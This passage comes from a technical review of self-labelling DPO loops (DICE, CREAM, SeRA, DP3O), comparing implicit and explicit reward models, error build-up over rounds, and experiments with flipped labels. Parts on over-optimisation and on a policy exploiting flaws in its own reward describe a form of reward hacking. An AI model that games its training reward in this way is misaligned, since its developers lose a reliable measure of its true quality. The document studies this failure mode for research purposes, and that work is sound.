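| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics responses | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

New responses in DICE answer prompts from the seed data in different words, so they are most like the rows with familiar subjects, where the explicit reward model usually does better. But the implicit reward did better by almost 10 points when models trained on general chat were tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this result, which might matter for a loop that moves to prompts from a new domain.

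*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* tests new answers to familiar prompts more directly. The researchers trained both labellers on UltraFeedback, then collected responses to the dataset's validation prompts from two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of them trained with iterative DPO. GPT-4 labelled the responses. With Gemma 2B, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one on both sets. But because the responses came from a different model, the test doesn't show whether the implicit reward has an advantage when it labels its own policy's responses.

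### Is judging easier than writing?

Another reason the implicit reward may label less accurately is that the policy behind it also has to learn to write good responses, which Swamy and colleagues suggest is harder than judging them.

Razin and colleagues accept that this may explain differences between the trained policies, but they show that it can't explain the difference in labelling accuracy. An implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin m while the probability of writing a correct response rises by a factor of at most exp(m / β). If m is 1 and β is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A model that originally wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts might still need about 45 million attempts to write one, even though its implicit reward could rank answers perfectly.

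An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, confirmed this. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than an explicit model (98.0%), but the Pythia model produced no valid routes itself. In separate tests, removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not close the accuracy gap, and neither did training explicit models on the representations of all intermediate tokens.

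### Reconciling the results

The way Chen and colleagues selected their pairs could explain the whole conflict, but other differences may have contributed. Their explicit reward model agreed with GPT-4o only 62.4% of the time, and it may have been weaker than it needed to be. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* used the same supervised Mistral model and also trained on UltraFeedback, with settings chosen by a search. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit model scored 81.6% and the implicit reward 81.7%. On five other datasets, the explicit model averaged 69.2% and the implicit reward 66.4%. An explicit model trained from this base model can therefore at least match the implicit reward.

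That tie also conflicts with the 10-point gap that Razin and colleagues measured on UltraFeedback. The experiments used different base models and training recipes, and the implicit reward's accuracy seems to vary more between experiments than the explicit model's. A developer who gets poor results from the implicit reward should check the DPO settings before blaming the method.

The gap may also depend on model size. On unfamiliar datasets, Gemma's explicit reward model beat its implicit reward by 3.0 to 4.4 points at 2 billion parameters, but by only 1.0 to 2.0 points at 7 billion. Mistral 7B still had gaps of 2.0 to 4.9 points, so size alone does not explain the difference. On RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, Gemma 2B's explicit reward model did better than the implicit reward after training on two of three datasets and worse after training on the third.

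The amount of seed data may also explain the difference. Zephyr was trained on 60,000 pairs and the Pythia models on about 4,700. If the implicit reward needs more data because it is more flexible, as Zhang and colleagues argue, a small seed set would reduce its accuracy more than a separate reward model's. No experiment has varied the size of the seed set for both labellers and measured their accuracy on new responses.

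### When the policy is its own labeller

In a self-labelling loop, the labeller scores responses with a log-ratio and is also the policy being trained. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues separated these two features in *D2PO* (2024). They collected a small number of true labels during training and used a labeller to rank many more of the policy's new responses. The labeller was an explicit reward model, a separate DPO model trained only on the true labels, or the policy itself, which also trained on the machine-labelled pairs.

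Singhal and colleagues tried four simple tasks with known rewards, such as using as many different nouns as possible in 50 tokens. The explicit reward model and the separate DPO model performed about equally well overall. When the policy labelled its own responses, training failed to converge on two tasks and did poorly on a third. They suspect that training the policy on its own noisy labels made its later labels worse. The models were tiny, with 125 million parameters in three of the tasks, but the result suggests that using the policy as the labeller can cause more trouble than using an implicit reward.

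The policy was the best labeller on the remaining task. The true reward on that task was a response's log-probability under a larger model minus its log-probability under a smaller one, which is almost the same form as an implicit reward. The policy's advantage there may be a coincidence, but it adds to the concern that the gold model used by Zhang and colleagues favoured explicit reward models.

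Explicit reward models also have a weakness. When Singhal and colleagues kept one frozen, its accuracy on the policy's new responses generally fell as training continued, in some cases to near 50%. This supports Kim and colleagues' suggestion that a fixed reward model works less well as the policy moves away from its training data. When Singhal and colleagues retrained the reward model on new true labels, it stayed accurate and was often more accurate than the policy's implicit reward.

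### Teaching the policy with an explicit model

Zhang and colleagues used their findings to design a method that benefits from an explicit reward model without sampling any new responses. Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O) has three steps:

1. Train an explicit reward model on the seed pairs.
2. For each seed pair, compute the probability q that the reward model gives to the recorded preference.
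3. Train the policy on a mixture of the recorded label and this probability.

The mixture sets a target for the policy's confidence in each label:

t = α + (1 − α)q

loss = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

Here p is the policy's current confidence, as in DPO. When α is 1, the target is always 100% and the method is ordinary DPO. When α is 0, the target is the reward model's probability. If the reward model gives a recorded preference only 60% and α is 0.5, the target is 80%. Once p exceeds 80%, the gradient reverses and lowers it. Like SPA's softened labels, these lower targets give doubtful pairs less influence.

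The table gives results for Pythia 2.8B under the gold reward model.

| Training | New responses | Average win rate (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 63.26 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | No | 67.95 | 1.55 |
| Three rounds, implicit labels | Yes | 66.76 | not reported |
| Three rounds, explicit labels | Yes | 72.69 | 2.67 |
| Three rounds, explicit probabilities | Yes | 74.25 | not reported |

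DP3O did slightly better than the loop with implicit labels, although it trained only on old responses. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO with explicit labels, but DP3O scored 4.7 points lower, so sampling new responses still helped when the labels were good. Using the reward model's probabilities within the loop, instead of converting them into winner and loser labels, added another 1.6 points.

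On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O had a length-controlled win rate of 17.6% on Mistral 7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO. On Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 1.1 points. The theory does not guarantee an improvement, because soft targets make the training loss less noisy but also pass on the reward model's mistakes. The benefit therefore depends on how accurate the reward model is.

DP3O also made the policy's own implicit reward more accurate than ordinary DPO did. A developer could therefore replace the seed DPO run with DP3O and start a self-labelling loop from the resulting policy, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this combination.

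## How do labelling errors build up from round to round?

DICE's first-round labels for Zephyr matched GPT-4o's judgement on about 70% of pairs, so about 30% were wrong by that standard. One round can still improve a model if the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. Over several rounds, errors can accumulate in three ways. The labeller may misrank the same kind of response every time. Each new labeller may learn the mistakes in the previous one's labels. The policy's responses may also become so alike that noise determines which one is labelled better.

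### The same misranking in every round

A single mistake that never changes is enough to turn improvement into decline. The numbers below are an illustration, not experimental results. Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| True quality | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Factor applied in each round | 2 | 1 | 3 |

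The implicit reward correctly ranks A and C above B, but wrongly ranks C above A. Each round multiplies the probabilities by these factors and rescales them to add up to 1. An exact round of DICE would do the same, because it repeats the seed run's change to the probabilities.

| Rounds completed | A | B | C | Mean quality | Wrong labels on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.600 | 32% |
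| 1 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.684 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.707 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.691 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.657 | 95% |

Mean quality rises for the first two rounds because training removes B. After that, little of B is left, and training mainly replaces A with C. Mean quality drops below its starting level in the sixth round and eventually approaches 0.5, the quality of C.

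The last column gives the share of wrong labels when the policy samples two different responses at random. The labeller is right on 68% of such pairs at first and on 5% at the end, although its ranking never changes. It was accurate at first because many pairs contained B, which made them easy to compare. Training removes these easy comparisons and leaves the one that the labeller gets wrong. An accuracy measured in the first round, such as DICE's 70%, may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy in the third.

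The KL penalty does not prevent this. Each round replaces the reference model with the current policy, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves in one round but not in total. Scoring against the original supervised model, as SPA does, would speed up the decline in the exact case, because the push would then grow each round. Mean quality over three rounds would be 0.684, 0.691 and 0.564. In practice, where training is not exact, the original model has worked better as the reference.

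### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Researchers call it over-optimisation when a policy keeps improving by the measure it trains on while its true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised responses against the second model, and tracked the gold model's scores.

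DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL penalty, most of the 6.9B runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. Of the three losses, IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation.

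The win rates fit a formula from the earlier work on reward models:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here R is the true reward gained, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are fitted constants. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's win rates as a stand-in for the true reward. In the formula, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times as far from the reference as the peak.

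This gives a rough idea of how many self-labelled rounds a model can go through before it loses what it gained. For small changes, d grows in proportion to the total push, so two exact rounds of DICE would leave the policy about three times as far from the supervised model as the seed run did. If the seed run had ended at the peak, those two rounds would erase the whole gain. DICE improved both of its models for two rounds, so their seed runs probably stopped well short of the peak. The formula comes from runs on a fixed dataset, so fresh responses may also have moved the peak further out.

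The decline is hard to detect from accuracy on preference pairs. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy and the policy's quality. Adding a length penalty to the DPO loss changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell.

One cause is that the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the training pairs. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where one training pair prefers response 1 to response 2, another prefers the reverse, and neither includes response 3. The loss is lowest whenever responses 1 and 2 are equally probable, so a policy that always writes response 3 fits the data as well as one that never does. In a small simulated task, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. *Rethinking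 DPO* (2025) also measured such a shift. When training lowers the combined probability of the two responses in a pair, that probability must go to other responses.

Unlike ordinary DPO, a self-labelling loop carries the harm from the trained model into the next round's labels, because the implicit reward measures how much training raised a response's probability. Suppose the three responses begin at one third each and training moves them to 5%, 5% and 90%. With β at 0.1, response 3 has an implicit reward of 0.10 and the others each have −0.19. The policy will sample response 3 often and the labeller will prefer it every time, although it appeared in no seed label.

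### Errors passed from one labeller to the next

The ranking stayed fixed in the illustration with responses A, B and C, but it changes in DICE and SPA because each round's labeller is a policy trained on the previous round's labels. DICE is especially exposed to errors in those labels because, from the second round on, its score reflects only what the last round changed. A mistake in one round's labels therefore affects the score used to label the next.

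A simple calculation, again only an illustration, shows how accuracy could decay. Suppose the initial labeller is right on 70% of pairs, and each new labeller agrees with the previous one on 90% of new pairs, with independent errors. The next labeller is right when it copies a correct ranking or reverses a wrong one:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

After two more rounds, accuracy is about 63% and then 60%. Each round keeps only 80% of the previous labeller's lead over guessing.

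Random labelling errors probably build up less than errors that follow a pattern, such as favouring long answers. DPO trains on thousands of pairs, so random errors partly cancel out, and the new labeller may even be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out, and the policy can learn them as easily as it learns a real preference.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes self-training as a form of iterated learning, in which each learner studies the output of the one before it. It cites a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily amplifies the biases a model started with. The proof assumes that the model learns from examples in its prompt roughly as Bayesian statistics prescribes. The 2026 paper extends the framework to fine-tuning, but on sampled text rather than preference labels. If the result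 carries over to preference labels, the patterns that a policy learns most readily should gain influence with every round, whether or not people prefer them.

Response length is an obvious possible source of accumulating errors. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well length predicts the implicit reward on a policy's own samples, and found a stronger relationship in smaller models and in models trained with a tighter KL constraint. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies more on simple features. Small models might therefore accumulate length-related errors fastest, though the experiment covered only single training runs.

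Other biases can grow without affecting general benchmarks. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) trained models repeatedly on synthetic text and tested them on Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of short biographies that tests whether a model identifies occupations equally well for women and men. The gap between women and men generally widened over the rounds, before scores on the knowledge test MMLU fell significantly. When the models trained on human-written text instead, the gap stayed between about 11 and 13. These models learned by imitating text rather than from preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about DICE. But it is a reason not to assume that nothing else has changed when MMLU scores stay flat, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' self-labelling experiment.

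Evidence from preference training is harder to interpret, because SPA's implicit reward became less accurate on honesty and harmlessness over the rounds, but so did the implicit reward from the PairRM loop. Singhal and colleagues came closer to isolating inherited errors, because their self-labelling policies failed on tasks where a separate DPO labeller did well.

### Responses that grow alike

A labeller can also become less useful even if its scores are no less accurate. If the policy's responses to a prompt become more similar, the true differences between them shrink, but the error in the labeller's scores may not.

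Suppose that true quality varies among the responses with standard deviation s, and that the labeller adds an independent error with standard deviation e, both normally distributed. The expected difference in true quality between the responses with the highest and lowest scores out of 16 is then

3.53 × s² / √(s² + e²)

With s and e both equal to 1, the difference is 2.5, and the labeller ranks a random pair correctly 75% of the time. If s falls to one third while e stays the same, the difference drops to 0.37 and the accuracy to 60%, so a threefold loss of variety makes the pairs almost seven times less informative.

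Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured this effect in a loop where Llama 3.1 8B graded its own responses. They ran four rounds, each with 5,000 prompts and seven sampled responses per prompt. To apply the same standard in every round, they had GPT-4o-mini score the preferred and rejected responses. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold over the rounds, and the model's internal representations of the paired responses became more similar.

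They also argue that the training signal itself disappears. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

−β × (1 − σ(m)) × (g_w − g_l)

where m is the margin, and g_w and g_l are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of g_w − g_l is at most a constant times the distance between the two responses' representations. As that distance approaches zero, so does the update. The constant depends on the pair and could be large, so the theorem doesn't say how similar two responses must be before learning slows noticeably.

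*AIPO* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the gradient. It reports that the two responses in a self-generated pair have higher log-probabilities and are much more alike than those in pairs from other sources, and that they are hard for a reward model to rank accurately. It hypothesizes that forcing a policy to separate two very similar, very probable responses makes the gradient too large, which leads to long, uninformative answers. The two accounts disagree about the size of the update, but in both, similar pairs make poor training data.

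The loop that Wang and colleagues studied was still improving in the fourth round. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.73% before training to 13.29%, 17.00%, 17.54% and 19.92% over four rounds. Part of the ninefold drop may also come from the scoring scale, which ends at 5 and so compresses the differences between good responses. But pairs of similar responses do seem to have limited the gains. When the researchers used the initial model's response as the rejected one whenever it was the worst, the fourth-round win rate rose to 25.73%.

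Labelling errors could build up more with the implicit reward than with a prompted judge. A judge's whole-number grades often tie, and Wang and colleagues drop a prompt when the best and worst grades are equal. The implicit reward almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so DICE makes a pair for every prompt, however small the difference in scores, and training treats that pair like any other.

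### The third round of DICE

Chen and colleagues ran DICE and their LLM-as-a-judge loop for a third round. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Labeller | Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward (DICE) | Zephyr | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
| Implicit reward (DICE) | Llama 3 | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| LLM-as-a-judge | Zephyr | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
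| LLM-as-a-judge | Llama 3 | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |

In the third round, DICE's length-controlled win rate fell by almost seven points on each model, erasing about three-quarters or more of the gain from the first two rounds. Raw win rates also fell by nearly five points on both models, so the length correction did not create the drop. Replaying seed data did not prevent it, although that data supplied half of Zephyr's pairs and a tenth of Llama 3's.

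Repeated misranking would produce a rise followed by a fall, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the reused prompts caused this pattern. They also point out that earlier self-improvement methods reported gains for no more than three rounds, which corresponds to two rounds of DICE because DICE starts from a model already trained with DPO.

The LLM-as-a-judge results give their explanation some support. On Llama 3, the judge loop lost 4.94 points in its third round and ended below the starting model. It reused the same prompts as DICE but did not use the implicit reward, so something common to both loops may have caused the drop. Loops with new prompts have also kept improving for longer. Wang and colleagues' self-graded loop was still improving in its fourth round, and Zhou and colleagues' implicit-reward loop made gains in its third.

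On Zephyr, though, the judge lost only 0.19 points in the third round, while DICE lost 6.69 with the same prompts. Reused prompts alone can't explain that difference, and they played no part in SPA's stalled third round. Most plausibly, reused prompts and labelling errors both contributed. Repeating the third round of DICE with new prompts would show how much each matters.

DICE's decline was also much steeper than the one in the illustration, where quality fell gradually after its peak. Hard labels may be part of the reason, since they don't limit how far a round pushes the policy. Chen and colleagues did not measure how accurate the labels were after the first round or how similar the responses had become, so we can't separate the three kinds of error using their results.

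### What changes with an external reward model

A fixed external reward model doesn't inherit errors from earlier rounds, because it never trains on the loop's labels, but it can repeat its own mistakes in every round. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found that biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. They also found that the reward models favour the styles of particular language models. A policy trained against such a reward model for several rounds will tend to move towards whatever the reward model overrates.

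An external reward model's mistakes, however, do not change with the policy's. When DPO accidentally makes a bad response more probable, the response's implicit reward also rises, but its score from the external model stays the same. If that score is low, the next round will sample the response, reject it and make it less likely.

As the policy changes, both explicit and implicit reward models have to label less familiar responses, and the implicit reward seems to be less accurate on them. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compared the two on several datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons on data like its training set, and in over 90% of comparisons on unfamiliar data. When the same researchers trained Gemma 2B over successive rounds, most of the benefit came in the first. The second added only 0.30 points with the explicit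 labeller and 0.11 with the implicit one. The gains levelled off even though both labellers stayed fixed and so could not pick up errors by training on their own labels.

Developers can also retrain an external reward model on new labels. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested how much this helps over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the policy's latest responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these labels, then optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it using reinforcement learning.

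Retraining reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it in any version. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances in the runs that restarted the policy from the supervised model each time. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Improvements shrank after the third round.

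DICE and SPA both start each round from the previous round's model, which Wolf and colleagues found risky. When they kept training a policy that had over-optimised early, its average gold score did not get above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had learned from new, accurate labels. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable option. Their policies were small and trained under a very weak KL penalty, so 300 steps of DPO would probably do less damage. But a policy that can't recover with fresh labels from outside is unlikely to recover with labels it made itself.

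### Training on flipped labels

Zhang and colleagues tested how many wrong seed labels an iterative loop can tolerate. They flipped 30% or 45% of the preference labels at random, trained an explicit reward model once on the noisy labels, and used it to label three rounds of new responses from Pythia 2.8B. Each round used a new third of the prompts and eight responses per prompt.

Before any labels were flipped, only about 70% matched the gold ranking. Flipping 30% of all labels would lower that to about 58%, and flipping 45% would lower it to about 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

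The table gives average win rates under the gold reward model.

| Training | No flips (%) | 30% flipped (%) | 45% flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.26 | 49.13 | 37.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.24 | 40.85 | 19.34 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.84 | 44.15 | 12.80 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.69 | 54.40 | 11.33 |
| DP3O | 67.95 | 59.60 | 39.89 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, the policy still improved in every round and finished 5 points above offline DPO. The reward model evidently averaged out much of the noise. With 45% flipped, each round made the policy worse, and it ended far below offline DPO.

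By the third round of that run, the policy won only 16.8% of comparisons with the supervised model it had started from, and most of the decline came in the first round. The reward model had probably learned a rule that ran against the gold ranking, since random labels would give DPO no consistent direction and so would not cause such a decline. The loop then applied this rule to the best and worst of eight responses. Because the reward model stayed fixed, this looks like the same misranking repeated in every round, but without the early improvement in the illustration.

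The same noise affected DP3O much less, probably because it trains on soft targets. A reward model that does little better than chance gives probabilities near 50%, which have little effect on training. Iterative DPO labels one response the winner and the other the loser even when the preference is this weak, and DICE does the same with the implicit reward.

Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the noise experiment with the implicit reward as the labeller. The implicit reward might tolerate less noise, since it memorised random labels in their earlier test while the explicit reward model did not. The closest evidence is Chu and colleagues' test, in which flipping seed labels hurt Mistral but helped Llama 3, so it is still uncertain how much noise it takes for a self-labelling loop to start making its model worse.

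## Which safeguards make the labels more reliable?

Because a self-labelling loop has no true labels to check against, CREAM and SeRA use indirect signs to identify doubtful labels. CREAM checks whether two successive policies rank the same responses similarly, and SeRA measures the gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair. Both methods target labelling errors in general, whereas DICE's length penalty corrects one known bias. CREAM and SeRA work well against random errors, but they can't detect a mistake that every policy in the loop makes, and successive policies seem to share most of their mistakes.

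### How CREAM uses disagreement

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, start from the problem that a labeller must pick a winner even when two responses are equally good. Several independent reward models would expose such pairs by ranking them differently. A self-labelling loop has no independent reward models, but it does have the policy from the previous round. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied responses that grow alike.)

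A round of CREAM has five steps:

1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt.
2. The current policy's implicit reward ranks them.
3. The previous policy's implicit reward ranks the same five responses. Both scores use the initial model as the reference.
4. The agreement between the two rankings, averaged over all prompts, gives a weight C for the whole round.
5. The best and worst responses in the current ranking form a pair, and the policy trains on all the pairs with a loss that depends on C.

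Kendall's tau measures the agreement. It compares every pair of responses in the two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. CREAM rescales this to run from 0 to 1:

C = (τ + 1) / 2

Suppose the current policy ranks five responses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the previous policy ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Two of the ten pairs are reversed (1 with 2, and 4 with 5), so τ is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6 and C is 0.8. If there are no ties, C is the share of pairs that both policies put in the same order.

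The loss has two parts, one for the label and one for its reverse:

loss = −C log σ(m) − (1 − C) log σ(−m)

The gradient is proportional to C − σ(m), where m is the margin between the preferred and rejected responses under the policy in training. Training therefore widens the margin only until the policy's confidence in the label equals C. When C is 0.8, the margin stops growing at 1.39. SPA's softened labels have the same form, but SPA softens only the most doubtful tenth of the pairs, by a fixed amount. CREAM softens every pair by an amount that depends on how well the two rankings agree.

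CREAM uses one average weight for all prompts, so it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. Wang, He and colleagues also tried a separate weight for each prompt, which lowered Llama 3's final accuracy from 83.37% to 82.24%. They attribute the single average's advantage to its lower variance. Kendall's tau is noisy when computed from only five responses.

If the two policies disagree on more than half the pairs, C drops below 0.5 and the loss trains the policy to prefer the response it ranked worst. This happens because C is an approximation. Wang, He and colleagues derive the loss by adding a penalty, with strength λ, on confident preferences. The exact weight on the label is then (1 + λ) / (1 + 2λ), which never falls below one half. CREAM sets λ to the share of reversed pairs and replaces the exact weight with C = 1 − λ, which is accurate only when λ is small.

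The CREAM paper considers near-total reversal very unlikely, since each policy learned from its predecessor's labels. But its tables conflict on the average C for the first round, with one giving 0.73 and another 0.39. The lower figure would mean that training pushed weakly against the labels. Low agreement would not be surprising in that round, because the previous policy is also the reference and its implicit reward is therefore zero for every response. CREAM instead ranks responses by that policy's log-probability, which can give a quite different order.

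### Why convergence does not make the labels right

Wang, He and colleagues prove that the basic loop, without the weight C, converges. They treat each round as two steps that lower the same loss:

1. Hold the policy fixed and choose the labels that minimise the DPO loss. For each pair, this means preferring the response with the higher implicit reward, which is how the loop labels pairs anyway.
2. Hold the labels fixed and train the policy to minimise the loss.

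Neither step can raise the loss, and the loss can't fall below zero, so its value must settle.

However, this loss measures only how well the policy agrees with its own labels. Suppose a policy gives the worse response in every pair a 60% chance of being preferred. The first step labels all the worse responses as preferred, for an average loss of 0.51. If training then raises the policy's confidence to 99%, the loss falls to 0.01 and the loop has nearly converged, even though every label is wrong.

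The proof also relies on two assumptions that don't hold in a real loop. It assumes that each training step reaches an exact minimum, but with hard labels the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite margin. It also compares losses across rounds as if the responses stayed the same, although each round samples new ones. In the experiments, the loop that the theorem describes got much worse with more rounds.

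### Results against the plain loop and an external reward

CREAM's loop starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 3,400 human-written answers from the Open Assistant dataset, rather than with DPO on preference pairs. The first round's implicit reward therefore reflects how imitating those answers changed the model, and no outside preference labels enter the loop.

Wang, He and colleagues measured accuracy on five tests with known answers: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (both science questions), OpenBookQA, SIQA (questions about social situations) and GSM8K. Scoring against known answers avoids the biases of a language-model judge, but it is less informative about open-ended writing than AlpacaEval 2. Most of the 21,000 training prompts came from the training sets of the same five tests.

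The CREAM paper compares its method with the same loop without regularisation, with a version that penalises large changes from the reference, and with a version of CREAM whose C was chosen by hand. Another baseline, Oracle, replaces the implicit reward with InternLM2, a separately trained reward model, and also uses the correct answers to the training questions. The table gives average accuracy.

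| Labels and training | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, no regularisation | 48.00 | 40.08 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Implicit reward, penalty on change | 48.40 | 48.08 | 81.03 | 81.81 |
| CREAM with a fixed C | 48.22 | 49.95 | 80.89 | 81.29 |
| CREAM | 48.83 | 50.51 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| External reward and correct answers | 58.86 | 59.35 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

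The supervised models scored 49.35% and 80.24% before the first round. On Llama 2, the plain loop lost more than nine points in two rounds, while CREAM gained 1.16 points. The external baseline gained 10 points from the same start, so better labels helped far more than cautious use of poor ones. A fixed C did nearly as well as CREAM on Llama 2, so much of the benefit there may come from softening all the labels rather than from measuring agreement.

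On Llama 3, CREAM finished 1.25 points above the external baseline, which is surprising for a loop with no access to the answers, but most of that lead comes from GSM8K. The baseline's GSM8K score fell from 80.82% to 76.04% in its second round, while CREAM's rose to 81.73%. That difference accounts for 1.14 points of the average lead. On the other four tests, CREAM led on two, tied on one and trailed on one. Its final average was only 0.28 points above the baseline's first-round average. So CREAM roughly matched training on good labels on Llama 3, and the baseline seems to have overtrained.

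Other ways of making the loop more conservative helped less on Llama 3. Wang, He and colleagues trained three policies with different learning rates and averaged their rewards, which gave 81.34% after two rounds. Multiplying the DPO loss by 0.25 gave 81.32%. A prompted judge did worse than the implicit reward and left the model at 77.17%, three points below where it started.

CREAM also beat the plain loop on a larger model. On Llama 2 13B, the plain loop fell from 55.41% to 49.33% over two rounds, while CREAM rose to 57.46%.

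### Six models, and what happened to the agreement

An appendix reports Llama 3 runs that continue to a sixth model, M6. M1 is the supervised model, so M6 has been through five self-labelled rounds.

| Model | No regularisation (%) | CREAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 80.24 | 80.24 |
| M2 | 80.99 | 81.72 |
| M3 | 80.71 | 83.37 |
| M4 | 79.32 | 83.65 |
| M5 | 75.55 | 83.08 |
| M6 | 68.59 | 82.73 |

Without regularisation, accuracy peaked after one round and then fell faster each round. With CREAM, it peaked after three rounds and lost less than a point over the next two. This is the paper's best evidence, because the 14-point gap at M6 is too large to blame on noise. It supports using CREAM to make a loop safer to run for several rounds, but gives little reason to run more than three.

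CREAM also made successive policies agree much more on how to rank responses, as the table shows for Llama 3. The last column gives the share of prompts for which both policies picked the same best and worst responses. Random rankings of five responses would match in this way 5% of the time.

| Policies compared | Method | Kendall's tau | C | Same best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 and M1 | No regularisation | −0.22 | 0.39 | 3% |
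| M2 and M1 | CREAM | 0.46 | 0.73 | 19% |
| M3 and M2 | No regularisation | −0.08 | 0.46 | 12% |
| M3 and M2 | CREAM | 0.84 | 0.92 | 59% |

In the plain loop, the rankings of successive policies agreed no more than unrelated rankings would. Each round trained the model on preferences that mostly did not carry over to the next round, which may help explain why the model deteriorated. With CREAM, agreement rose to 92%.

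High agreement between rankings does not mean they are accurate, however. Wang, He and colleagues tested the rankings against known labels, using RewardBench and a set of self-generated pairs. Even with CREAM, accuracy was at most 70%, which was higher than for the other self-labelling methods but far below the level of agreement. High agreement also weakens the safeguard. With C at 0.92, the loss lets margins grow to about 2.4, as if 92% of the labels were right.

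### How SeRA uses margins

*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the size of the score difference to identify doubtful labels. It measures this difference with the implicit reward margin, leaving out the factor β.

The first round is ordinary DPO on all N seed pairs. Before each later round, SeRA assembles a new training set of the same size from two sources:

1. It computes the margin of every seed pair and keeps the 70% with the largest margins.
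2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, and the implicit reward pairs the best with the worst. SeRA keeps the pairs with the largest margins, enough to fill the remaining 30%.

SeRA's filter can remove some mislabelled seed pairs, because their labels come from outside the policy and may conflict with its scores. If the policy scores the recorded winner 2 points higher than the loser, the margin is 2. If someone had swapped the labels, the margin would be −2 and SeRA would almost certainly drop the pair. On self-labelled pairs the margin is never negative, because the response with the higher score always becomes the winner. The filter therefore removes pairs with similar scores, but it can't remove a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by a wide margin.

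Ko and colleagues warn that a policy judging its own data may introduce bias or exploit flaws in its own reward. From the third round on, they average the rewards from two successive updates:

r_t = (1 − γ) log(π_{t−1} / π_{t−2}) + γ log(π_{t−2} / π_{t−3})

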